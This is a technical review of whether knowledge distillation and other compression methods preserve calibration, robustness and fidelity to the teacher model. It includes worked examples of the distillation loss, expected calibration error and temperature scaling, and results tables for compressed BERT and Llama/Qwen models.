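# Whether Distilling Language Models Degrades Calibration, Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Reliability, and How to Test for It

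## Distillation, pruning and the models studied

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Engineers use it because large networks are slow and expensive to run, while the student costs a fraction as much and performs almost as well on the tasks people usually check. Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that one small model could learn what an ensemble (a group of models that pool their predictions) had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean later developed the idea further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and called it distillation.

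Distillation is one of several ways to compress a network. Pruning, the main alternative considered here, deletes parts of a large network. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* that researchers have judged both methods mostly by accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. Two models with the same accuracy on such data can still differ in how confident they are, how they perform on unfamiliar data, and whether they are less confident on the inputs they get wrong.

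### Logits, the softmax and the distillation loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order. The largest probability at $T=1$ usually serves as the model's confidence in its answer.

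Ordinary training raises the probability of the labelled class and does not distinguish among the wrong ones. A trained teacher does distinguish among them, and distillation tries to pass that information on. Write $p$ for the student's probabilities, $q$ for the teacher's and $y$ for the correct class. The standard loss is then

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\bigl[-\log p_y(1)\bigr] + \alpha\,T^2 \sum_i q_i(T)\,\log\frac{q_i(T)}{p_i(T)}$$

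The bracket is the usual cross-entropy on the label. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy with the teacher's softened probabilities, which is equivalent for training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that this cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change. The factor $T^2$ offsets the shrinking of the softened term's gradients, which scale as $1/T^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the label term. After training,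 the student runs at $T=1$.

Take an image of a cat and three classes. The logits below are invented for illustration.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Student's logits | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, $T=1$ | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Student, $T=1$ | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Teacher, $T=4$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student, $T=4$ | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

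The student predicts the right class but has not learned that a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. At $T=1$ this error adds little to the loss. The label term is 0.036 and the KL divergence is 0.016, so with $\alpha=0.5$ the loss is about 0.03. At $T=4$ the divergence is 0.054, the factor of 16 raises it to 0.86, and the loss is about 0.45. The gradient on the "dog" logit, almost zero at $T=1$, is now large enough to push that logit up.

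If the student matched the teacher's probabilities exactly at $T=4$, its logits would equal the teacher's up to a constant, so the two would also agree at $T=1$. A perfect student would therefore be as confident as the teacher, even where the teacher is miscalibrated. Real students don't match exactly, and the example shows that the gap between student and teacher probabilities at the training temperature can differ considerably from the gap at $T=1$, where users read the confidence.

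An experiment by Hinton and colleagues gave an early hint of how a student can fall short. They distilled a recogniser of handwritten digits after removing every 3 from the student's training data. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, mostly because its bias term for that class was far too low. When they raised the bias by an amount chosen on the test set itself, it got only 14 wrong. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits, but before the correction it predicted 3 too rarely.

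### BERT and ResNet

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a text model built from Transformer layers, in which attention lets each word's representation draw on all the other words in the passage. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Pre-training hides some words in books and Wikipedia articles and trains the network to predict them. Fine-tuning then adds one classification layer with a softmax and continues training on labelled examples of a single task. A common task is natural language inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

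*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) presented ResNet, a family of image classifiers from 18 to 152 layers deep. Each block of layers adds its input back to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction to its input. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a 34-layer network without these shortcut connections had a higher error rate (28.5%) than an 18-layer one (27.9%). Adding the connections reduced the 34-layer network's error rate to 25.0%.

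Most of the controlled evidence on compression and reliability comes from these two families, for reasons that seem practical. A classifier with a fixed list of classes gives one answer and one confidence for each input, so the two are easier to check against each other than they would be for a generated paragraph. Devlin and colleagues report that the fine-tuning behind any of their results takes an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, Google's machine-learning chip, so an experimenter can test many random seeds and levels of compression. ResNet comes in several depths, which can serve as teachers and students. Habit also seems to play a part. *S2AP* (2025), a pruning paper, still uses a ResNet-18 and the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset as a testbed. However, both families are far smaller than the generative models that people now distil, and results from them may not carry over.

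### Task-agnostic and task-specific distillation

In task-specific distillation, researchers fine-tune the teacher on a task, then train the student to imitate it on that task. In task-agnostic distillation, they train the student to imitate the pre-trained teacher, and users fine-tune the student later.

DistilBERT is the best-known task-agnostic student. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) kept 6 of BERT's 12 layers, which left 66 million parameters. They trained the student with three losses. One matches the teacher's softened word predictions, one is the ordinary masked-word loss, and one aligns the direction of the two models' hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers. The student kept 97% of BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, but its score on one of them, a small inference task called RTE, fell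 from 69.3 to 59.9. When they removed each ingredient in turn, dropping the softened word predictions lowered the GLUE average by 2.96 points, and starting from random weights instead of every second layer of the teacher lowered it by 3.69. So a good part of DistilBERT's benefit from BERT came from copying weights before distillation began.

*MiniLM* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) trains the student to reproduce two internal patterns from the teacher's last layer, without matching its output probabilities. One is the attention weights from each word to every other word, and the other is the similarity between the words' "value" vectors, which hold the content that attention passes along. Both patterns are tables with one row and one column per word. Their size doesn't depend on the network's width, so teacher and student can differ in width as well as depth. With 66 million parameters,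 MiniLM averaged 80.4 on eight tasks, against 81.5 for BERT and 75.2 for DistilBERT in the same comparison.

In the standard recipe, neither DistilBERT nor MiniLM trains on a teacher's class probabilities for the final task. Their confidence on that task comes from fine-tuning on ordinary labels, so overconfidence in such a model is not by itself evidence against the loss given above. A second, task-specific round of distillation can train the model on a teacher's outputs for the task. When Sanh and colleagues tried this on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, DistilBERT's share of exactly right answers rose from 77.7% to 79.1%, compared with 81.2% for BERT.

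### Learning from probabilities, from text and from the student's own output

A generative language model is a classifier that runs repeatedly. At each step, a softmax over the whole vocabulary gives probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, so the distillation loss applies at every position. Kim and Rush (2016) called this word-level distillation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* and also presented a sequence-level method for machine translation. In the sequence-level method, the teacher translates every training sentence, and the student then trains on those translations as if they were correct answers. This works without access to the teacher's probabilities, but it discards much of the teacher's uncertainty. In Kim and Rush's German–English experiments, the single translation they kept for each sentence had, on average, 1.3% of the teacher's probability.

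Both methods train the student on text it didn't write. In use, the student continues its own text, so an early error can lead to a context that its training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by training the student on its own text. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) have the student respond to a prompt, then run the teacher over that response to get the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position, including those after a mistake. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the student writes again. A setting between 0 and 1 fixes the fraction of training that uses the student's own text. With a T5 teacher of about 3 billion parameters and T5 students of 77 to 800 million, they found that on-policy training improved the students 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as the older methods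 did, depending on the task.

The loss above uses forward KL, which penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are plausible under the teacher. Reverse KL penalises it for putting probability where the teacher puts little, so a small student tends to concentrate on a few of the teacher's options. Agarwal and colleagues found that output became less varied as they moved from forward to reverse KL. This loss of variety is a reason to measure confidence separately, although it is not the same as overconfidence.

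Later versions differ in how much of the teacher's information they use. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common one compares teacher and student only on the token the student picked. *OPRD* (2026) matches hidden states instead of outputs. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance when it has to continue from a student's mistaken beginning.

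### Pruning

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as neurons, channels or attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). For a given number of deleted weights, unstructured pruning generally preserves more accuracy, as *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) notes, but ordinary hardware gains little from scattered zeros. At moderate sparsity, a layer pruned this way often runs slower than the full one, according to *Lightweight Software Kernels and Hardware Extensions for Efficient Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2025). That paper also describes a compromise called N:M pruning, which keeps N non-zero weights in every group of M. Recent NVIDIA chips support the 2:4 pattern directly. Structured pruning leaves a smaller, regular network that runs faster on any hardware.

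Pruning is usually done in cycles. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (2026) recommends training the network fully, removing a small share of the least important weights, retraining to recover accuracy, and repeating. Retraining matters for any comparison with distillation, because a change in confidence after pruning may come from removing weights or from the extra training.

Du and colleagues compared pruning and distillation on BERT. They removed up to 70% of the weights during fine-tuning, starting with the smallest, and in a separate experiment removed 28 of the 144 attention heads. They compared DistilBERT and MiniLM with two controls of equal size that involve no distillation: BERT's own first six layers and a six-layer model pre-trained from scratch. Such controls are needed to separate the effect of distillation from the effect of model size.

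### Shifted data

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) defines a domain as a joint distribution over inputs and outcomes, $P(X,Y)$, so a shift occurs whenever this distribution differs between source and target. This definition covers at least three situations that experiments should distinguish.

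A new domain is a natural change of subject or style, as when a classifier of film reviews receives reviews of kitchen equipment. Corrupted inputs are familiar examples altered by, for instance, blur or typing errors, while adversarial inputs are familiar examples altered to cause a mistake. The remaining situation involves shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without being the reason for it. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes a simple case from the Waterbirds dataset, where a model can classify bird photographs by the water or land in the background and ignore the bird. A test set built to defeat this shortcut breaks the link between background and label.

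The standard test of this sort for language inference is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). In ordinary training data, guessing that one sentence entails another because they share words is often correct. HANS contains many pairs for which that guess is wrong, like "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer", which share every word though the first does not entail the second. In Du and colleagues' experiments, an uncompressed BERT scored 84.2% on MNLI, the usual inference benchmark, and 59.8% on HANS.

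A model that is robust to one kind of shift may not be robust to others. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) cites work on image models in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones. A claim that distillation harms robustness is therefore of little use unless the kind of shift is specified.

### The properties at issue

Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, a doctoral thesis on making efficient models trustworthy, treats reliability as a matter of calibrated confidence, of recognising shifted data and of abstaining where confidence is not to be trusted. The properties at issue here are close to these:

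- Calibration: of the answers that a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right.
- Robustness to distribution shift: accuracy should hold up on data unlike the training data.
- Selective prediction: confidence should be lower on the inputs that the model gets wrong, so that a threshold can tell it when to abstain.

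## Whether a student that matches the teacher's accuracy matches the teacher

Readers who learn that a student has kept most of its teacher's score, as DistilBERT did on GLUE, may conclude that it can take the teacher's place. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. The student scores about as well as the teacher on the main test.
2. A student that scores about as well as its teacher also shares the teacher's other important properties, such as calibration and robustness.
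3. The teacher is reliable in these respects.
4. Therefore, the student is reliable in these respects.

The argument is valid, so its soundness depends on its premises. Experimenters can measure the scores directly, but they need separate evidence that the teacher is reliable, because an accurate teacher can still be badly calibrated. The weakest premise, which papers rarely state, is that equal scores imply equal reliability. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026), a position paper, calls this the retention assumption.

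### The assumption in symbols

Let $T$ be the teacher, $S$ the student and $m$ the main metric, such as accuracy. Let $c_1,\dots,c_k$ be the other capabilities that matter for the intended use. The retention assumption is then

$$m(S)\approx m(T)\;\Longrightarrow\;c_i(S)\approx c_i(T)\quad\text{for every relevant } c_i$$

To explain why this can fail, Wang describes distillation as a lossy projection. Let $\Phi(M,x)$ list everything relevant that one could observe about model $M$ on input $x$: its answer, its confidence, whether it abstains and so on. Training and evaluation use only part of this list. Write $P_A$ for the operation that keeps the entries in a subset $A$ and discards the rest. Distillation makes the kept entries similar, but that does not settle the others:

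$$P_A\Phi(S,x)\approx P_A\Phi(T,x)\;\not\Rightarrow\;\Phi(S,x)\approx\Phi(T,x)$$

Two objects of different heights can likewise have identical shadows when the light is directly above them. For any capability $c$, Wang defines the "off-metric loss" as the average difference between teacher and student on inputs where that capability matters:

$$\Delta_c=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_c}\bigl[d_c\bigl(\phi_c(T,x),\phi_c(S,x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

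Here $\phi_c$ is an observable proxy for the capability, $d_c$ measures the difference, and $D_c$ is the distribution of test inputs. For calibration, $\phi_c$ could be the model's confidence, and $D_c$ could contain ambiguous or shifted inputs.

This argument shows that equal accuracy does not guarantee equal reliability. Most real students that match their teacher's accuracy could still match its reliability. Wang cites many studies in which students differ from their teachers, but does not estimate how common or how large the differences are. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how well accuracy predicts reliability.

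### Equal accuracy on ten items

Suppose a teacher and a student answer ten yes-or-no questions.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Teacher | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Student | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |

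Both models get seven of the ten items right, but they disagree on six because the student corrects all three of the teacher's mistakes and makes three new ones.

If the teacher's accuracy is $a_T$ and the student's is $a_S$, the share of items on which they agree lies between $a_T+a_S-1$ and $1-|a_T-a_S|$. Agreement is lowest when the two models make their mistakes on different items. Two models with 90% accuracy can therefore disagree on up to a fifth of the items.

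Two models that give identical answers can still differ in confidence. On ten questions, a teacher might be 95% confident in its seven right answers and 60% confident in its three wrong ones, while a student that gives the same answers is 95% confident in all ten. A system that sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human reviewer would catch all of the teacher's mistakes and none of the student's.

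### Fidelity and loyalty

Fidelity is how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, whether or not either is correct. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measures it in two ways. The first is top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which both models rank the same class first. It is 40% in the table above. The second is the average KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, which takes every class into account.

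A student can agree with its teacher on most inputs without imitating it. Two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if they were trained separately. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a control student the same way but from a different teacher. If the control agrees with the original teacher as often as the real student does, the real student's agreement comes from both it and the teacher being accurate.

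Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, proposed similar measures for compressed versions of BERT. Their label loyalty is the same as top-1 agreement. Probability loyalty compares whole distributions. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p$ for the student's and $r=\tfrac12(p+q)$ for their average, it is

$$L_p=1-\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)}$$

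The quantity under the root is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Unlike KL, it is symmetric and always finite. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, label loyalty is perfect for that item, but probability loyalty is about 0.75 (using natural logarithms).

Xu and colleagues wanted both for practical reasons. Some systems save time by stopping the computation once the model is confident enough, and a compressed model with shifted probabilities would stop too early or too late. The researchers also wanted the deployed model to behave like the one its developers had tested.

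### Loyalty and robustness of compressed BERT models

Xu and colleagues compared compression methods on MNLI, a language-inference benchmark, with a fine-tuned 12-layer BERT as the teacher. They tested distillation, pruning, quantization and module replacement. For pruning, they removed 45% of the attention heads. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, either by rounding the weights after training (post-training quantization) or by training the model to adapt to the rounding (quantization-aware training). The module-replacement method, BERT-of-Theseus, gradually replaces the teacher's layers with more compact substitutes.

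They also attacked each model with TextFooler, a program that changes words in the input and queries the model to find a version it gets wrong. The last column gives each model's accuracy after the attack.

| Model | MNLI accuracy (%) | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.5 | 100 | 100 | 8.1 |
| Teacher's first six layers, fine-tuned | 81.1 | 87.7 | 84.9 | 4.4 |
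| Six layers, distillation loss only | 81.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 6.2 |
| DistilBERT | 82.4 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 5.9 |
| TinyBERT (distilled) | 82.7 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 6.7 |
| BERT-PKD (distilled) | 81.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 6.4 |
| Head pruning | 80.9 | 87.8 | 85.5 | 9.1 |
| Post-training quantization | 80.7 | 89.6 | 80.8 | 40.2 |
| Quantization-aware training | 83.4 | 89.7 | 88.2 | 6.8 |
| Module replacement | 81.8 | 88.1 | 82.5 | 8.3 |

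DistilBERT's accuracy is only 2.1 points below the teacher's, but it gives a different answer on about 11% of the items. Most of these differences don't add to the accuracy gap, because the student also corrects some of the teacher's errors and replaces others with different wrong answers.

The cleanest comparison is between the two six-layer models with 81.1% accuracy. Both start from the same layers of the teacher, but one was trained on labels and the other on the teacher's probabilities. Distillation raised label loyalty by 1.5 points and probability loyalty by 4.6, and left the model slightly less vulnerable to the attack. As Xu and colleagues note, distillation has an advantage on probability loyalty because its training loss is closely related to that measure. The small gain in label loyalty is more surprising, since it means that most of the agreement with the teacher arose without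 a distillation loss.

Accuracy under attack did not track loyalty. Post-training quantization had the lowest probability loyalty but by far the highest accuracy under attack, 40.2% compared with the teacher's 8.1%. Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding the weights acts as regularisation, which reduces overfitting. When they fine-tuned the quantized model again, its accuracy under attack fell to 7.1%, although its ordinary accuracy rose. Because the gain disappeared after fine-tuning and was measured with only one attack program, it is weak evidence that quantization makes models robust in general.

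The researchers then applied the distillation loss to models they had compressed in other ways. For the pruned model, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.2% and probability loyalty from 85.5 to 93.0. Ordinary fine-tuning brought its accuracy to 83.2% but left probability loyalty at 85.5. So a distillation loss can preserve the teacher's probabilities when retraining on labels does not, even if that retraining recovers most of the accuracy.

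### Students with enough capacity to copy the teacher

These differences may arise because a six-layer student is too small to reproduce a 12-layer teacher. Stanton and colleagues removed that explanation by using self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher. The student could therefore match the teacher exactly by having the same weights. They trained the student only on the teacher's probabilities, without the true labels.

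Researchers first tested distillation on an easy problem, recognizing handwritten digits. They trained a small network on 200 images and distilled it into a student using hundreds of thousands more. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-56 student agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the distillation data. With little extra data, the student was more accurate than the teacher, and its accuracy fell as its fidelity to the teacher rose.

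The same low fidelity appeared with other image networks, on the much larger ImageNet and in a classifier of film reviews. Doubling the student's depth improved its agreement with the teacher by only 2 to 3 points. This left two main explanations. The distillation data may not have contained enough information to determine the teacher's behaviour, or training may have failed to find a student that matched the teacher on those data.

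To test whether the training data caused the disagreement between student and teacher, the researchers distilled an ensemble of five ResNet-56 teachers using many kinds of altered and synthetic images. The best method reached 86% agreement on test images, against 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops at the same temperature. Control students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. More varied data increased agreement, but by too little to explain the gap between student and teacher.

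The evidence for a failure of training is stronger. In a simpler experiment with ResNet-20, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the distillation data after 300 passes through it. After 5,000 passes, far more than people normally use, agreement was still only 83%. The student was then started from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, the student settled on a poor solution, but at 37.5% it reached nearly 100% agreement. The student could therefore represent the teacher's behaviour, but ordinary training from random weights led it to a different and worse solution. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights did not help.

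A student needs many examples to match the teacher on new inputs, but the more examples it gets beyond the teacher's own training data, the harder it is to match the teacher on all of them. With several heavy image alterations combined, the student's agreement with the teacher on the distillation data fell to 60%.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* links higher fidelity to better calibration, at least for students distilled from groups of teachers. The student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. In one experiment, the researchers trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100, then distilled them into students using either the same half or the unseen half. Students that reused the teacher's data were more accurate, but had lower fidelity and a higher expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

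*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) also found that, in most of its image and language experiments, students exaggerated the teacher's confidence levels, meaning that a given change in the teacher's confidence went with a larger change in the student's. On images, the effect was most consistent where the teacher was least confident. Training for about twice as long did not remove the mismatch on those inputs in the two image settings that the researchers checked.

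### Fidelity when data are scarce

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, gave students only a fraction of the teacher's training data. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, students trained on labels reached 35.4% accuracy, and distillation added 25.5 percentage points. With all the data, distillation added only 2.1 points. Across data sizes, students with larger gains in accuracy also had larger gains in agreement with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%. As a revision to Stanton and colleagues' conclusion, the researchers propose that most of the benefit is associated with fidelity to the teacher, but that perfect fidelity isn't necessary.

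But part of this correlation follows automatically from accuracy. The teacher's accuracy was about 74%, so a student with 35% accuracy can agree with it on at most 61% of inputs, while a student with 61% accuracy can agree on up to 87%. Anything that raised a weak student's accuracy this much would probably raise its agreement too. The result makes fidelity a more plausible explanation for the benefits of distillation on small datasets, but showing how much of the agreement comes from copying would require a control student distilled from a different teacher.

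### Evidence from larger language models

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, extended the comparison to generative models. Their main experiments compressed two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with seven methods: two for pruning (SparseGPT and Wanda), three for quantization (GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant) and two for distillation (Minitron and Low-Rank Clone). Both distillation methods first derive a smaller network from the teacher and then train it to imitate the teacher.

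They used more than 40 datasets to measure performance on knowledge, reasoning, multilingual tasks and instruction following, and reliability in six dimensions taken from an earlier benchmark, TrustLLM. They expressed each compressed model's score as a percentage of the original model's, so 100 means no overall change and a score above 100 is an improvement. The table gives the range for the three quantization methods and the individual scores of the distilled models, rounded to whole numbers.

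| | Llama, quantized | Llama, Minitron-Depth | Llama, Minitron-Width | Qwen, quantized | Qwen, Low-Rank Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 97–100 | 92 | 95 | 99–100 | 92 |
| Reasoning | 81–88 | 47 | 61 | 95–99 | 57 |
| Truthfulness | 91–93 | 71 | 54 | 93–95 | 96 |
| Safety | 84–102 | 86 | 84 | 87–96 | 72 |
| Fairness | 68–77 | 69 | 75 | 67–103 | 124 |
| Robustness | 97–99 | 84 | 79 | 102–104 | 102 |
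| Privacy | 88–96 | 62 | 70 | 94–103 | 95 |
| Ethics | 96–100 | 82 | 86 | 100 | 95 |

How much of the teacher's performance a student keeps depends on the test. Minitron-Width kept 95% of Llama's performance on knowledge tests but only 61% on reasoning tests. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned compression methods to the knowledge tests they usually report.

The researchers then ranked 17 combinations of method and model by how much performance each had kept, and compared this ranking with the one for each reliability dimension. Retained performance did not significantly predict safety (a rank correlation of −0.04), privacy (0.33) or fairness (0.36), but it did predict truthfulness (0.73), robustness (0.86) and ethics (0.90). With only 17 combinations, a correlation must be at least about 0.5 to count as significant, so the results for privacy and fairness are compatible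 with a moderate relationship. The combinations also come from two original models, which makes them less informative than 17 independent cases.

Quantization preserved reliability more consistently than distillation did, especially on Llama. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of imitation, because the Minitron models have half of Llama's parameters, while the quantized models keep all of them at lower precision. Low-Rank Clone and Minitron also differ in their teachers and in how much text they were trained on (about 20 billion tokens versus 200 billion). The results do show that a developer who wants a smaller file loses less reliability by quantizing. The 4-bit Llama models take up 5.4 GB, compared with about 8.5 GB for the Minitron models and 15 GB for the original. The Minitron models, however, generated text faster than any quantized model.

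None of the six reliability dimensions measures calibration. Truthfulness covers misinformation, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Robustness covers accuracy on noisy and out-of-distribution inputs, and safety covers harmful requests and needless refusals. Von Rad and colleagues use "calibration" to mean the sample texts that a pruning or quantization method uses to decide how to compress the model. The strong correlation they found for robustness is therefore no evidence that a model's confidence stays calibrated when compression preserves its performance.

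### When a student should differ from its teacher

Low fidelity is not always bad. A student can only be more accurate than its teacher if the two disagree somewhere, and Stanton and colleagues observed this in self-distillation. Wang agrees and adds that a student may refuse fewer harmless requests than its teacher, or avoid inheriting the teacher's overconfidence.

The measures described above cannot separate such improvements from damage. Wang calls $\Delta_c$ a loss, but it measures distance, so it can be as large for a student that improves on its teacher as for one that falls short. Top-1 agreement has the same limitation. In the ten-item example, the student's three corrections and three new mistakes count equally as disagreements. Distinguishing them requires the correct answers, so a high fidelity score is reassuring only if the teacher is known to be good at what is being tested.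 Wang's position paper proposes a Distillation Loss Statement, in which researchers would report which differences are harmful, acceptable, intended or unmeasured.

Improvements can also cause trouble in a system built around the teacher. If its developers chose the confidence threshold for human review by testing the teacher, a student with different probabilities will send a different share of inputs to reviewers, even if those probabilities are more accurate. The developers would have to choose a new threshold for the student.

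## Calibration, and whether distilled classifiers inherit it

Developers who send low-confidence answers to a human reviewer are assuming that confidence tells them something about accuracy. Calibration makes this assumption precise. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a share $p$ are right, for every value of $p$:

$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the correct class and $\hat P$ the confidence. A model is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident where its confidence is lower. Calibration is defined for a particular data distribution, so a classifier can be calibrated on film reviews but badly overconfident on reviews of kitchen equipment.

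### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Experimenters can't check this definition directly, because few predictions in a test set have exactly the same confidence. They usually sort the $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin $B_m$:

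$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. Papers report ECE as a fraction or a percentage. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, also split ECE into an overconfident part, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and an underconfident part, which counts the rest. The choice of bins and the size of the test set affect the estimate.

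Suppose a teacher and a student each answer 1,000 questions and get 850 right.

| | Items | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, more confident answers | 600 | 0.95 | 570 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Teacher, less confident answers | 400 | 0.70 | 280 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Student, more confident answers | 900 | 0.98 | 792 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Student, less confident answers | 100 | 0.60 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

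The teacher's ECE is 0 and the student's is $0.9\times0.10+0.1\times0.02=0.092$, although the two are equally accurate. Almost all of the student's calibration error comes from the 900 answers with 98% confidence. If that confidence were justified, about 18 of them would be wrong, but the student gets 108 wrong.

A low ECE does not make a model's confidence useful. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, give the example of a model that always answers with 50% confidence on a yes-or-no task where half the answers are yes. It is calibrated, but its confidence never helps anyone decide which answers to trust. For this reason they also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and what turned out to be true. The full version adds up the squared differences for all classes and can reach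 2. A simpler version looks only at the chosen answer, and compares its confidence with 1 if the answer is right and with 0 if it is wrong. For a group of answers with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the simpler version comes to

$$(c-a)^2+a(1-a)$$

The first part measures miscalibration. The second is small when a group's answers are almost all right or almost all wrong, so a model lowers it by separating right answers from wrong ones. In the example, the teacher's Brier score is 0.1125 and the student's is 0.1284 (lower is better). A model that gave every answer the same confidence, 0.85, would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1275, slightly better than the student's.

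### Temperature scaling

Recalibration methods correct a model's confidence after training. Temperature scaling, the simplest of the common methods, divides all the model's logits by a single number $T$. Developers choose $T$ using held-out labelled data, called the recalibration set, usually by minimising cross-entropy on it. A value above 1 lowers confidence, and a value below 1 raises it. Scaling doesn't change how the model ranks the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

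Temperature scaling and distillation use the same temperature formula, but distillation divides by the temperature only during training, while temperature scaling does so whenever the model is in use.

If the example above is a two-class task, the best temperature for the student is about 1.95, which lowers a confidence of 0.98 to 0.88 and one of 0.60 to 0.55. The ECE falls from 0.092 to about 0.003. The Brier score improves to 0.119 but remains worse than the teacher's 0.1125. The teacher separated 600 questions that it nearly always got right from 400 that it often got wrong, while the student gave 900 of the 1,000 the same confidence. No temperature can recover that distinction, because all 900 answers get the same new confidence.

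### Transfer between models of the same size

Guo and colleagues tested whether a student inherits its teacher's calibration. Their informal reason to expect this is that the distillation loss penalises any difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, which pulls the student's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, towards the teacher's. This reasoning applies whether the teacher is well or badly calibrated.

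They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT with about 125 million parameters, on classification tasks from GLUE. Their first experiment used RTE, the small inference task on which DistilBERT lost so much accuracy. They built teachers from one to six separately trained models and divided the teachers' logits by temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 in steps of 0.02. This made some teachers far too confident and others not nearly confident enough. Since temperature doesn't change the ranking of the classes, teachers with the same number of members had almost the same accuracy. They then distilled each teacher into a student and tested both on RTE and on three other inference tasks. Teachers with larger calibration errors generally produced students with larger calibration errors, which differences in the teachers' accuracy can't explain because they were so small. The correlation was mostly positive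 across several measures of calibration.

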